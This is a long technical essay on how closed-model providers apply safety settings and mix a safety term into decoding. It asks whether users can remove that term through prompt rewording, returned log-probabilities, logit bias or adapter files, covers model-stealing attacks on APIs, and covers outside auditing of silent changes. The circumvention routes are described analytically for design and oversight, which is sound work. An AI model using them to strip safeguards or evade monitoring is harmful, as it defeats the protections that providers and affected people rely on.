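OpenAI runs other checks that don't depend on this setting. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, introduced with GPT-5, that sort requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off access to the model. It can also delay its reply to a suspicious user until a check finishes, and if the reply fails, the user receives no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar automated checks across ChatGPT, its coding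 agent Codex and the API. OpenAI documents no setting that lets a developer turn these checks off.

### Cohere's modes

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, stopped offering an "off" safety setting with Command R7B, released in late 2024, though callers can still use it with older models. Cohere's *Safety Modes* describes the setting, which callers can include in each request. The default, "contextual", allows information about sensitive subjects but not replies that could lead to harm. "Strict" avoids sensitive subjects altogether. When Cohere asked for a gory account of how people died of the plague, its model refused in strict mode and answered in contextual mode.

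A caller who wants "off" therefore has to choose an older model. If a request includes tools or documents, the server uses contextual mode regardless of which mode the caller chose. As with Gemini, protections against core harms stay on in every mode.

Cohere implements its safety modes as instructions in the prompt rather than as a numerical weight. With either method, removal depends on whether the server accepts "off".

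### Provider, developer and end user

A closed system usually involves three parties. The provider runs the model, an application developer writes software that calls it, and an end user types into that software. The "user" in the removal test is normally the developer, who chooses the settings for each request.

| Control | Who chooses | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's adjustable filters | Developer | The categories, classifiers and available thresholds |
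| Gemini's core protections | Provider | Everything |
| OpenAI's moderation policy | Developer | The moderation model and what each mode does |
| OpenAI's own safety checks | Provider | Everything |
| Cohere's safety modes | Developer | The instructions and the list of modes for each model |

End users don't choose any of these unless the developer lets them, for example with a content slider in the application. Google's Firebase guide puts the safety thresholds in the application's own code, with examples for phones and web pages. End users partly control code that runs on their devices, so a developer who needs the thresholds to hold should set them on a server instead. The agentgateway software does this for OpenAI's moderation policy. If the developer has configured a policy, the software replaces any value the application sends with the developer's own. Otherwise, the application's value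 goes through unchanged.

The provider can remove the safety term at any time, for itself or for customers it trusts, but customers can't remove it without the provider's permission. OpenAI has a special access programme for less restricted versions of its services in the life sciences, and Goodfire invited safety researchers to apply for access to the features it had filtered out.

Developers who want the safety term kept in force also depend on the provider, since they can't confirm from text alone that it is. They can send test prompts and watch for a change in the replies, but a slightly lower safety weight would be hard to tell apart from ordinary randomness or a model update. OpenAI's chat API has a field that identifies the configuration behind each reply, which would at least help developers notice that something had changed, but OpenAI now marks it as deprecated.

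### Prompts that weaken refusals

Rewording a prompt can make a model less likely to refuse, but it doesn't remove the safety term. Removal requires changing the rule that combines the scores, and a prompt changes only the model's input. When a safety reward model shifts the base model's scores, a new prompt can change the base model's part a great deal, but the safety weight w stays the same, so it still matters who holds the weight vector.

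In the earlier example, a safety reward model with a weight of 2 scores refusing two points above complying. Suppose a reworded prompt raises the base model's probability of complying to 0.90, lowers hedging to 0.08 and leaves 0.02 for refusing.

| Probability of complying | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety term | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| With the safety term | 0.09 | 0.35 |

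The rewording makes the system comply almost four times as often. But the safety term still divides the odds of complying rather than refusing by e⁴, or about 55, in both columns. Someone who could set w to zero would get the result in the top row with either prompt.

This calculation assumes that the reward model gives a reply the same score whatever the prompt. In practice the reward model usually takes the prompt as input too, so new wording could mislead both it and the base model. A provider could give it only the reply, but then it would lack relevant context, such as whether a question about a drug dose comes from a nurse or from someone in distress. With separate scoring, a prompt has to get past two models instead of one, which helps most when the two make different mistakes.

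The objection is much stronger when the safety setting is part of the prompt. Cohere's modes are instructions that the model receives alongside the user's text, so if the model follows the user instead, no separate component still scores the output. With NVIDIA's SteerLM model, anyone who can write the full prompt can change the toxicity value directly. Google describes its filters as "a guardrail, not an instruction", and a safety term in the mixing step is also a guardrail in this sense.

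Prompting is also less dependable than removing the safety term. Setting the term's weight to zero affects every request, but a wording that works for one question may fail for the next. Every attempt passes through the provider's servers, where a system like OpenAI's can count repeated high-risk requests and eventually cut off the sender.

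## APIs that return log-probabilities: what a user can recombine

When a server returns log-probabilities, users can do arithmetic on its output. Even if the provider holds every model and runs the mixing step itself, a user may be able to get around that step, depending mostly on which distribution the log-probabilities come from.

### Read access and write access

An API can offer read access, write access, or both. With read access, the server returns the log-probabilities of some candidate tokens. With write access, the caller can change the logits before sampling, usually by sending a logit bias for chosen tokens.

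Write access alone is fairly weak. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tested how much a caller can achieve with a single list of biases, one per vocabulary token, that the server adds to the logits at every step. They built the list from the model's own attempts at problems, favouring tokens that tended to lead to correct answers. Accuracy on the MATH mathematics problems rose from 30.3% to 33.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the GPQA science questions it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that is a gain of only three correct answers on a 45-question test. A list built for brevity made Llama's solutions 8% shorter, while a LoRA adapter trained for the same purpose halved their length. These experiments used open models rather than a commercial API.

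The caller also has to see the log-probability of every sampled token, because the method estimates how useful a token is by dividing by the model's probability of sampling it.

The main limitation is that the ideal correction depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. A fixed list of token biases can match it only if the correction follows the same pattern across tokens everywhere, apart from a constant. That is roughly true of formatting or of when to stop, but not of a safety term, which should favour refusal for a dangerous request and leave a request for a recipe alone. A fixed bias may outweigh the safety term for particular tokens, but it can't cancel the term in general, and the term stays in the sum at full weight.

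### What mixing on the user's side needs

A user needs three things from the server to run a mixing step locally with a remote model as one component.

The product rule requires a log-probability for every token that might be selected once the other components are applied. *AdaFuse* (2026) combines several models during generation and lists its need for token-level scores from each one as a limitation, since this restricts the method to open or fully accessible models. Averaging requires less access. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) picks one model at random at each step and samples the next token from it, which amounts to sampling from the average of the models' distributions. The user therefore needs only the sampled tokens, not their probabilities, but multiplying distributions has no equally simple shortcut.

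The models' tokens also have to be compatible. *When to Ensemble* (2025) gives the example of one model that writes "Sofia" in pieces, starting with "So", and another that has a single token for the whole word. The second model rarely saw "So" followed by the rest of the name in training, so its next-token distribution after "So" is unreliable. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in OLMo2-1B in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. The model gives " world" a probability of about 3% after "Hello", but gives "ld" only 0.05% after "Hello wor", although the resulting text is the same, because its tokenizer never splits the word there.

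Models with different tokenizers can be combined byte by byte. Hayase and colleagues do this by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, summing over all the tokens that fit the text so far. The sum can include a large part of the vocabulary, so a short list of top tokens would omit some of the terms. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called UniTe that needs less computation because it combines only the top few tokens from each model. UniTe is better suited to an API that returns short lists, but it ignores the remaining tokens.

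Finally, the server must continue from the token that the user chose. If the user's mix picks "mild" where the server would have written "sunny", the next distribution is useful only if it follows "mild". Some chat APIs always start a new reply instead of extending a partial one. Even when an API can extend a partial reply, intervening at every token of a 400-token reply takes about 400 requests. Combining models only at selected positions could reduce that number, and *When to Ensemble* reports that this gives better accuracy with less computation.

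If the API cannot continue a partial response that the user supplies, the user can still read the token distributions along the server's own text. But once the user picks a different token from the server's, the later distributions no longer apply. The user can therefore change only one token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for an essay.

### Three distributions a server could return

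The earlier example adds a safety reward, with a weight of 2, to a frozen base model's logits. The provider could return any of the following with each token.

| What the server returns | Comply, hedge, refuse | What a user can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed distribution | 0.09, 0.19, 0.71 | The provider's mix, with terms of the user's own added |
| Base model's distribution before mixing | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | The result with no safety term |
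| Each component separately | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and the rewards −1, 0, +1 | The result at any weight, including zero |

Returning only the mixed distribution reveals the least about its components. The server samples from this same distribution, so its log-probabilities reveal no more about the components than repeated sampling from a closed API would. A user who already had the safety component could separate it from the rest, so this design works best if the provider keeps that component private. A user can multiply in other distributions, which may make refusal less likely, but the provider's safety term remains in the product. A minimum weight on the safety term limits what the server samples, but it does not limit what a user could infer about the components from full log-probabilities returned at several permitted settings.

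The base model's distribution is the same as the mix with the safety weight set to zero. If an API returns this distribution and continues from tokens the user picks, the user can generate text without the safety term, even though the term applies to every reply the server samples itself. This meets the removal test without any unmixing. If the provider mixes tuned models instead, returning the helpful model's distribution has the same effect. A provider could do this by accident if its software records log-probabilities before the mixing step.

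An API that returns each component's scores separately exposes the most information. The user can recompute the mix at any weight, including a negative weight on the safety term. But separate scores would also let developers check at every token that the safety term is still in the sum. A provider could give the scores to an auditor under contract and return only the mixed distribution to everyone else.

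### What a top-5 list leaves out

Servers that return log-probabilities often do so only for the few most likely tokens. Suppose a travel company sends a remote model the prompt "The weather in Lisbon is", and the server returns the top five tokens with their log-probabilities. The company also has a small local model tuned on its brochures. Comparing that model with its untuned version gives a multiplier for each token, which shows how much the tuning raised or lowered the token's probability.

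| Token | Remote probability | Local multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| mild | 0.21 | 3 | 0.63 |
| warm | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| pleasant | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| hot | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| glorious (not in the list) | between 0 and 0.04 | 20 | between 0 and 0.80 |

The five visible probabilities add up to 0.90. The other 0.10 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 tokens, in proportions the list doesn't show. No unseen token can have a probability above 0.04, or it would have displaced "hot", so the company knows only that the probability of "glorious" is at most 0.04.

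The company can reliably reorder the visible tokens, which moves "mild" past "sunny". But "glorious" would rank ahead of both if its remote probability were above 0.0315, and the company can't tell from the list whether it is. Under greedy decoding, the company can be sure of its choice only if no unseen token has a multiplier above about 16.

The company can reorder the visible tokens, but it can't rebuild the distribution to sample from it, because that requires the total over all tokens, including the unseen ones. If the unseen tokens add nothing to the total, "mild" has a probability of 43%. If the unseen token "glorious" is at its upper bound, the probability of "mild" falls to 28%, before counting the other unseen tokens.

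A common workaround is to rescale the visible probabilities so that they add up to one. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, does this with the points of a rating scale and compares it to a forced-choice experiment. Rescaling keeps the order of the options but drops any probability outside them, which is harmless if the answer must be one of the options and misleading otherwise.

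Longer lists of log-probabilities lose less information. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained small add-ons called lenses to predict GPT-2 Small's output from its internal states, using either the full distribution or only the 256 most likely tokens. At the final layer, the divergence from the model's real output was 0.043 with the full distribution and 0.054 with the shorter list. The loss is modest, but 256 tokens is far more than five, and the experiment tested training rather than mixing.

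Truncating the list of log-probabilities protects a safety term much less if the server returns the base model's distribution instead of the mixed one, because greedy decoding needs only the first entry. In the safety example, that entry is complying in the base model's list and refusing in the mixed list. A shorter list makes it harder to combine the remote model with others, but it doesn't hide what the base model would most likely have written.

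### Combining a local model with a remote one

Most of the research on recombining log-probabilities has an ordinary aim, which is to adapt a model that the user can't retrain. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced the method that later work starts from. They take a small model in two versions, one tuned for the task and one untuned, and add the difference between their logits to the large model's:

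large model's logit + (small tuned model's logit − small untuned model's logit)

This is the product rule with weights of 1, 1 and −1. The large model contributes its broader knowledge, and the difference between the small models adds the effect of tuning.

Liu and colleagues used full logits to steer an untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with two 7-billion-parameter models, closing on average 88% of the gap to the version that Meta had tuned directly. On Toxigen, the share of toxic output fell from 67.4% to zero. On school-level mathematics, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, still well short of the directly tuned model's 51.8%. The person running the small models supplies the safety term, and can remove it by no longer adding the difference between the two models' logits.

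They then tried to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of the news with the same method, using only an API that returned the top five log-probabilities. They trained Llama 2 7B on recent articles and asked multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a collection drawn from news sites. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the local model scored only 37.2% by itself. But they found the training articles by searching for the test questions, ten articles for each, so a model trained on general news would probably have helped less.

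The API limited the experiment more than the result suggests. The experiment excluded 1.8% of the questions, around 60, because none of the four answer letters appeared in the top five tokens. The method also couldn't be applied to answers longer than one token, because the API would not continue a partial reply. The experiment shows that a short list of log-probabilities can support a choice between A, B, C and D, which is a much more limited task than steering a paragraph.

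*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of proxy-tuning, which trains the small model without any information about the large model it will later work with. Consistent Proxy Tuning fixes this by querying the large model for every training example, which is expensive. Xie, Wan and colleagues query it for about 1% of the examples and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to predict the large model's logits for the rest. Where the prediction is too uncertain, they query the large model.

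Their main experiments treat open models as if they were closed. Averaged over 11 tasks, accuracy for Llama 2 13B rose from 55.92% to 86.85%, using 1.38% of the queries that Consistent Proxy Tuning needs. Most of that gain comes from tuning on the tasks, since the 7B model reached 85.33% by itself after full fine-tuning. Adding the larger model raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

They also tested Qwen-Plus, a commercial model whose API returns top-5 log-probabilities, on RTE, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They worded the prompts to call for "yes" or "no", and both words almost always appeared in the top five. Fitting the Gaussian process took 31 calls, for a training set of 2,490 examples. Qwen-Plus alone scored 90.91%.

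| Local model | Tuned local model alone | Combined with Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80.73% | 91.27% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.55% | 91.27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.64% | 92.36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 92.36% | 93.45% |

On the 275 test examples, the best combination answered seven more correctly than Qwen-Plus alone and three more than the local 14-billion-parameter model alone. With the smallest local model, the combination answered only one more correctly than Qwen-Plus. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt, which needs no log-probabilities, gained two. The method works through a real API, but these small gains give little reason to use it on this task.

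The provider's safety filter blocked two of the test's original 277 examples, so checks outside the mixing step still apply to users who recombine log-probabilities on their own computers.

### The case for returning more

Several researchers want providers to share more than short lists of log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues ask them to share output probabilities at a minimum. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, where they present logits as a compromise between the provider and the developer. The provider keeps its parameters secret, while the developer gets more control over tone and style than prompts give and keeps its data private, which fine-tuning on the provider's servers would not allow.

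The Plugin method trains a local model to correct the remote one. At each step, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for every token and picks the token with the highest product. A more general correction, with a separate number for every pair of tokens, would need about 10 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 100,000, so Plugin uses one factor per token. The local model recomputes these factors as the text grows, which a fixed logit bias can't do. Plugin outperformed the other adaptation methods tested on four text-generation datasets, but it needs the remote model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary during both training and use.

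*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what users lose without logits. The task was to extract facts from text in a strict format. A program with access to the logits can rule out any token that would break the format, but without that access a small local model has to rewrite the remote model's finished answer. On one dataset, Llama 2 70B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29.4 with no constraints, 43.6 with rewriting and 55.8 with direct control through the logits. Rewriting also raised GPT-4's score from 45.2 to 52.4, and Geng and colleagues suspect that direct control would have raised it further.

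Researchers who measure models also have an interest in access to log-probabilities. Katz reads a model's probabilities for each point on a rating scale instead of asking it to write out an answer, which takes one pass through the model and shows how uncertain it is. Without log-probabilities, researchers have to estimate them by sampling many times, which takes many passes instead of one.

Most of these uses would work with the mixed distribution. Plugin learns to correct whatever distribution the server returns, and a format checker only has to rule out tokens. Researchers combined local models with GPT-3.5 and Qwen-Plus, which had already been through their providers' training. A provider could therefore return much longer lists for this kind of work without exposing the base model's distribution. Katz's measurements are an exception if the aim is to study the base model, because the mixed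 probabilities would describe the provider's whole system.

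## How providers restrict log-probabilities, and why

To combine a remote model with their own components, users first need the provider to return log-probabilities. The makers of the strongest closed models now mostly don't return them. OpenAI and Google tightened access in early 2024, after researchers warned them that log-probabilities could reveal secret parts of a model.

### What leaked in 2024

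A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large matrix, which produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, called the hidden size, is typically a few thousand, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The logits therefore can't vary independently, and the pattern in them can be used to work out the hidden size and, up to an unknown transformation, the matrix itself.

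No commercial API returned the full set of logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and accepted a logit bias, which together were enough to reconstruct the rest. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Recovering that model's matrix would have cost an estimated $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

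Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found much the same thing and did publish an estimate. They measured GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden size as at most about 4,600. They thought 4,096 most likely, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data could only raise the measurement. The work cost under $1,000. A conventional model with that hidden size has about 7 billion parameters, though they note that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more.

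If those guesses are right, the final matrix holds about 410 million numbers, or 6% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the next layer. A competitor could not have run GPT-3.5-turbo with what leaked, but these were the first exact parameters anyone had extracted from a commercial language model through its API.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

In 2023, OpenAI had already removed the combination of settings that let a caller ask the server to repeat a prompt along with its log-probabilities. This combination gave callers the model's score for any text, including text written by another model. A user needs such scores to include a remote model's score when ranking finished candidates. Callers can now see log-probabilities only for tokens that the server generates.

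Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their summary, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited requests that use log-probabilities and logit bias together. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never accepted a logit bias.

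OpenAI kept both logit bias and log-probabilities but separated them. A logit bias still affects which token the server picks, but Finlayson and colleagues report that the returned log-probabilities now describe the distribution before the bias is applied. Developers noticed within a day or so. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer dates the change to about March 4 and adds that the API began returning up to 20 tokens per position instead of five. The higher limit improved access for anyone who only wants to read the distribution and mix it with a local model.

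A provider with a safety term would have to apply this fix in the right order. Its server would need to add the safety term, record the log-probabilities, and then add the caller's bias. Recording them before adding the safety term would reveal the base model's unmixed distribution.

The 2024 changes made the leak more expensive to exploit but did not close it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their method costs a tenth as much with both logit bias and log-probabilities as with logit bias alone. They also list other defences, most of which make the API less useful to ordinary users or add work for the provider.

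| Defence | Cost |
|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Callers can no longer favour or discourage particular tokens |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Callers can still rule tokens out, but can't adjust them by degrees |
| Forbid log-probabilities and logit bias in the same request | Callers can't see what their bias did |
| Add noise to the logits | Every caller gets a less accurate model |
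| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | The provider has to track and pool queries across users, which is a privacy risk |
| Change the model's final layers | The model needs more computation |

Finlayson and colleagues think removing logit bias would prevent users from recovering a model's full outputs, since they know of no way to do so without it. However, they expect many customers to miss the feature.

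*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that even a single unmodified list of 20 log-probabilities is enough to identify the number format a model uses internally, a comparatively minor secret. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 computed logits in a 32-bit format, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

### The position in late 2026

OpenAI documents log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position and a logit bias between −100 and 100 for each token, where the extremes effectively ban or force the token. But support varies by model. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it writes its visible reply. Developers can switch reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1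 Sol, so the last two models return no log-probabilities.

With reasoning off, support for log-probabilities has been unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers compare results for GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4. All the models returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but several returned a server error when developers requested two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 later began to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Developers can also use the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI still lists without a shutdown date.

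Google has changed course more than once. An early version of the feature had a daily limit so low that one developer, in *Get logprobs at output token level*, reached it after three calls. In July 2025 the company introduced log-probabilities officially on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them to developers as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. They worked at first on the preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1, then stopped without warning, as developers report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*

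In August 2026, J_Kvt posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* on Google's forum, asking whether the missing support was a bug or a decision. Google staff replied that it was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, and its launch notice doesn't mention log-probabilities.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the server silently ignores the fields for log-probabilities and logit bias. A developer who moves an application to Claude therefore gets a normal reply without log-probabilities.

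Hosts of open-weight models are more likely to return log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model served by one company. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. These included all the available xAI models and many from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Some hosts advertise the feature. EmpirioLabs, a small host, lists it for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B, although Google has withdrawn it from its closed Gemini 3 models.

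| Provider and models | What callers can get | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No log-probabilities | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 tokens per position, only with reasoning off | Late 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 3.X | No log-probabilities | August 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | October 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude, through the compatibility layer | No log-probabilities or logit bias | Late 2026 |
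| xAI: Grok | 8 tokens per position | 2025 |
| DeepSeek's own API | 20 tokens per position | 2025 |
| Azure, Fireworks | 5 tokens per position | 2025 |
| Nebius, Lambda, Chutes and other hosts | 20 tokens per position | 2025 |

The last four rows come from Chauvin and colleagues' tests and may be out of date. xAI in particular now steers developers to a newer interface, and xAI's *Chat Completions* describes the older one as its predecessor. A new interface may also drop log-probabilities quietly. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer moving to Google's newer Interactions API complains that the log-probability fields had disappeared.

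### Stated and inferred reasons

Preventing model stealing is the only clearly documented reason for restricting log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google modified their APIs in response to their work, and one co-author worked at OpenAI.

Providers did not explain the later, much broader restrictions. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 lists which settings developers should remove but not why. An error message that developers quote from the GPT-5 series states only that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Google's "Working as intended" confirms only that it meant to withdraw the feature, and Anthropic's table has only the word "Ignored".

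Outsiders have suggested that providers restrict log-probabilities to prevent distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's output. An article republished by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that log-probabilities make distillation faster because each example carries more information. A list of 20 tokens with their log-probabilities shows how close the alternatives came, while a plain reply shows only which token the model picked. Finlayson and colleagues think the most dangerous result of their own work may be that copying methods that need full outputs become cheaper, by a factor of about 25 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Preventing distillation is a believable commercial motive, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would still return log-probabilities for 20 tokens from some of its GPT-6 models.

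The O'Reilly article also suggests that providers restrict log-probabilities for simplicity, because most developers want only a chat reply and providers design for them. Providers seem to be removing technical settings more generally, which gives this explanation some support. OpenAI's guide tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from the same requests as log-probabilities. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that two of Google's newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore both of those settings and also top-k, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable tokens. However, Carlini and colleagues warned in 2024 that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could leak logits too, so a company worried about model stealing might remove the same settings.

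Two more mundane reasons probably also play a part. First, full distributions are large. At four bytes per number, a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 400 kilobytes per output token, or 160 megabytes for a 400-token reply, which helps explain why APIs have only ever returned short lists. Second, a reasoning model has often chosen its answer before the visible reply begins, so the reply's log-probabilities would mostly reflect the model repeating that choice and would give little information about how close the choice was.

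None of these providers says that it mixes objectives at decoding time, so it is unsurprising that none gives protecting a safety term as a reason. The closest argument to a safety one concerns prefilling, in which the developer writes the start of the model's reply and the server continues it. The O'Reilly article acknowledges that prefilling gives attackers more opportunities, and notes that Anthropic stopped supporting it with its Claude 4.6 models. Mixing on the user's side needs a server that continues from a token the user chose, so removing prefilling also prevents this mixing, again as a side effect.

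A provider that did have a safety term to protect shouldn't rely on these practices. Over about two years, Google limited access to log-probabilities, then promoted them, then withdrew them. A product team could restore them to please customers without checking which distribution the server records.

### Losses for developers

Dong's guide shows what Google's customers could do with log-probabilities before they lost access to them. In its main example, Gemini classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The log-probabilities were −0.02 for neutral (about 97.9%), −4.82 for positive (about 0.8%) and −5.63 for negative (about 0.4%). A developer could accept only answers above 90%, or send a case to a person whenever the top two options were close. Dong also averages the log-probabilities over a whole answer to estimate how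 well the documents given to the model support that answer.

These numbers measure the model's confidence, and a confident model can be wrong. Developers want the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90% are correct. They need the probabilities to check calibration and correct for errors in it. Without them, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence in words, or can repeat the question and count the answers. Counting takes many replies when an outcome is rare. In the restaurant example, a developer would need about 600 replies on average to see "positive" five times.

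Even a list of 20 tokens can be too short for classification. If a company sorts its support requests into 50 categories, each list will omit at least 30 categories. The O'Reilly article recommends that providers return at least 20 log-probabilities again, and include those for the model's reasoning as well as its reply. It proposes a separate, more advanced interface for developers who want them, which would address the simplicity argument for restricting log-probabilities but not the distillation argument.

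### Auditing from the outside

Log-probabilities also let outsiders detect when a provider changes a model without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues developed the cheapest method so far. They send the server the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates. These values fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, because the server processes requests in varying batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore repeat the request, average the results for each token, and compare the averages from two periods. They then use a permutation test, shuffling the samples between the periods many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

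The method was tested on five open models and 290 altered versions of them, and compared with two methods that read only text. The score in the table is the chance that an altered model looks more different from the original than a second sample of the original does, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost assumes hourly tests for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
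|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is very large. The new method was also much better at detecting the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA adapters trained for only a few steps, because such adapters barely alter the model.

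Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose users might have expected to know exactly what they were getting. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. Nobody outside the companies can confirm the results. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one flagged change was probably a harmless tokenizer adjustment.

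The same method could detect the removal of a safety term but miss a small reduction in its weight. In the earlier example, the safety reward has a weight of 2. If the provider lowers it to 1.9, the probability of refusing falls from 0.715 to 0.687. Someone who could only read replies would need about 4,000 from before the change and 4,000 from after it to have a good chance of noticing. Log-probabilities show the shift in every response, but it averages only 0.09 across the three options. Chauvin and colleagues ignored average shifts below 1 in their live monitoring to avoid false alarms, so they would have missed this change. Removing the term altogether produces an average shift of about 1.3, which is above their threshold.

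The choice of prompt would also matter. The prompt "x" can reveal fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the whole model. But a safety reward model may well give every continuation of "x" the same score, and then its weight would have no effect on the log-probabilities. An auditor would need prompts where the safety term does affect them. Even then, the test would show only that something had changed, which might be the safety weight, the hidden instructions or the hardware.

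Finlayson and colleagues offer a way to narrow down what a provider has changed. A model's final matrix restricts the logits it can produce, and that restriction works as a signature. If the outputs change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably edited its hidden instructions or fine-tuned only the earlier layers. If the signature changes too, the final layer is different. They see this as a good reason to leave the leak unfixed, because customers can use it to check on providers and it does providers little harm.

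In principle, a signature could show whether a safety model is present. When a server adds the logits of two models with different final layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, the combined output can vary in up to 8,192 independent ways. Removing either model would lower that number. Nobody appears to have tried this test. It would fail if both models shared a final layer, for example because the safety model was an adapter that left that layer unchanged. It also requires the full distribution, which the 2024 changes made harder to obtain.

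Chauvin and colleagues motivate their work with three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached the version of Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An insider could lower a safety weight just as easily, and outside monitoring would be a useful check. But a provider can make monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens, which made the one-token test more expensive. Outsiders can't run the test at all on GPT-6 Astra, the Gemini 3 models or Claude.

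## Adapters that users can download or supply

Users can recombine little when a server returns no log-probabilities, but some users hold part of the model as an adapter file. A provider may publish a safety adapter for anyone to download, or let customers run their own adapters on its base model. Whether a user can remove the safety term depends mostly on who has the base model, because an adapter can't run without one.

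### What an adapter file contains

For each base-model matrix W that a LoRA adapter changes, the file holds the two thin matrices, B and A, and the software that loads the file replaces W with

W′ = W + BA

The software can also leave W unchanged and compute Wx + B(Ax) for each input x, which lets several adapters share one base model. A small configuration file accompanies the adapter matrices and records their width r, a scaling factor for BA and which of the base model's matrices to change. If the scaling factor is zero, W′ equals W.

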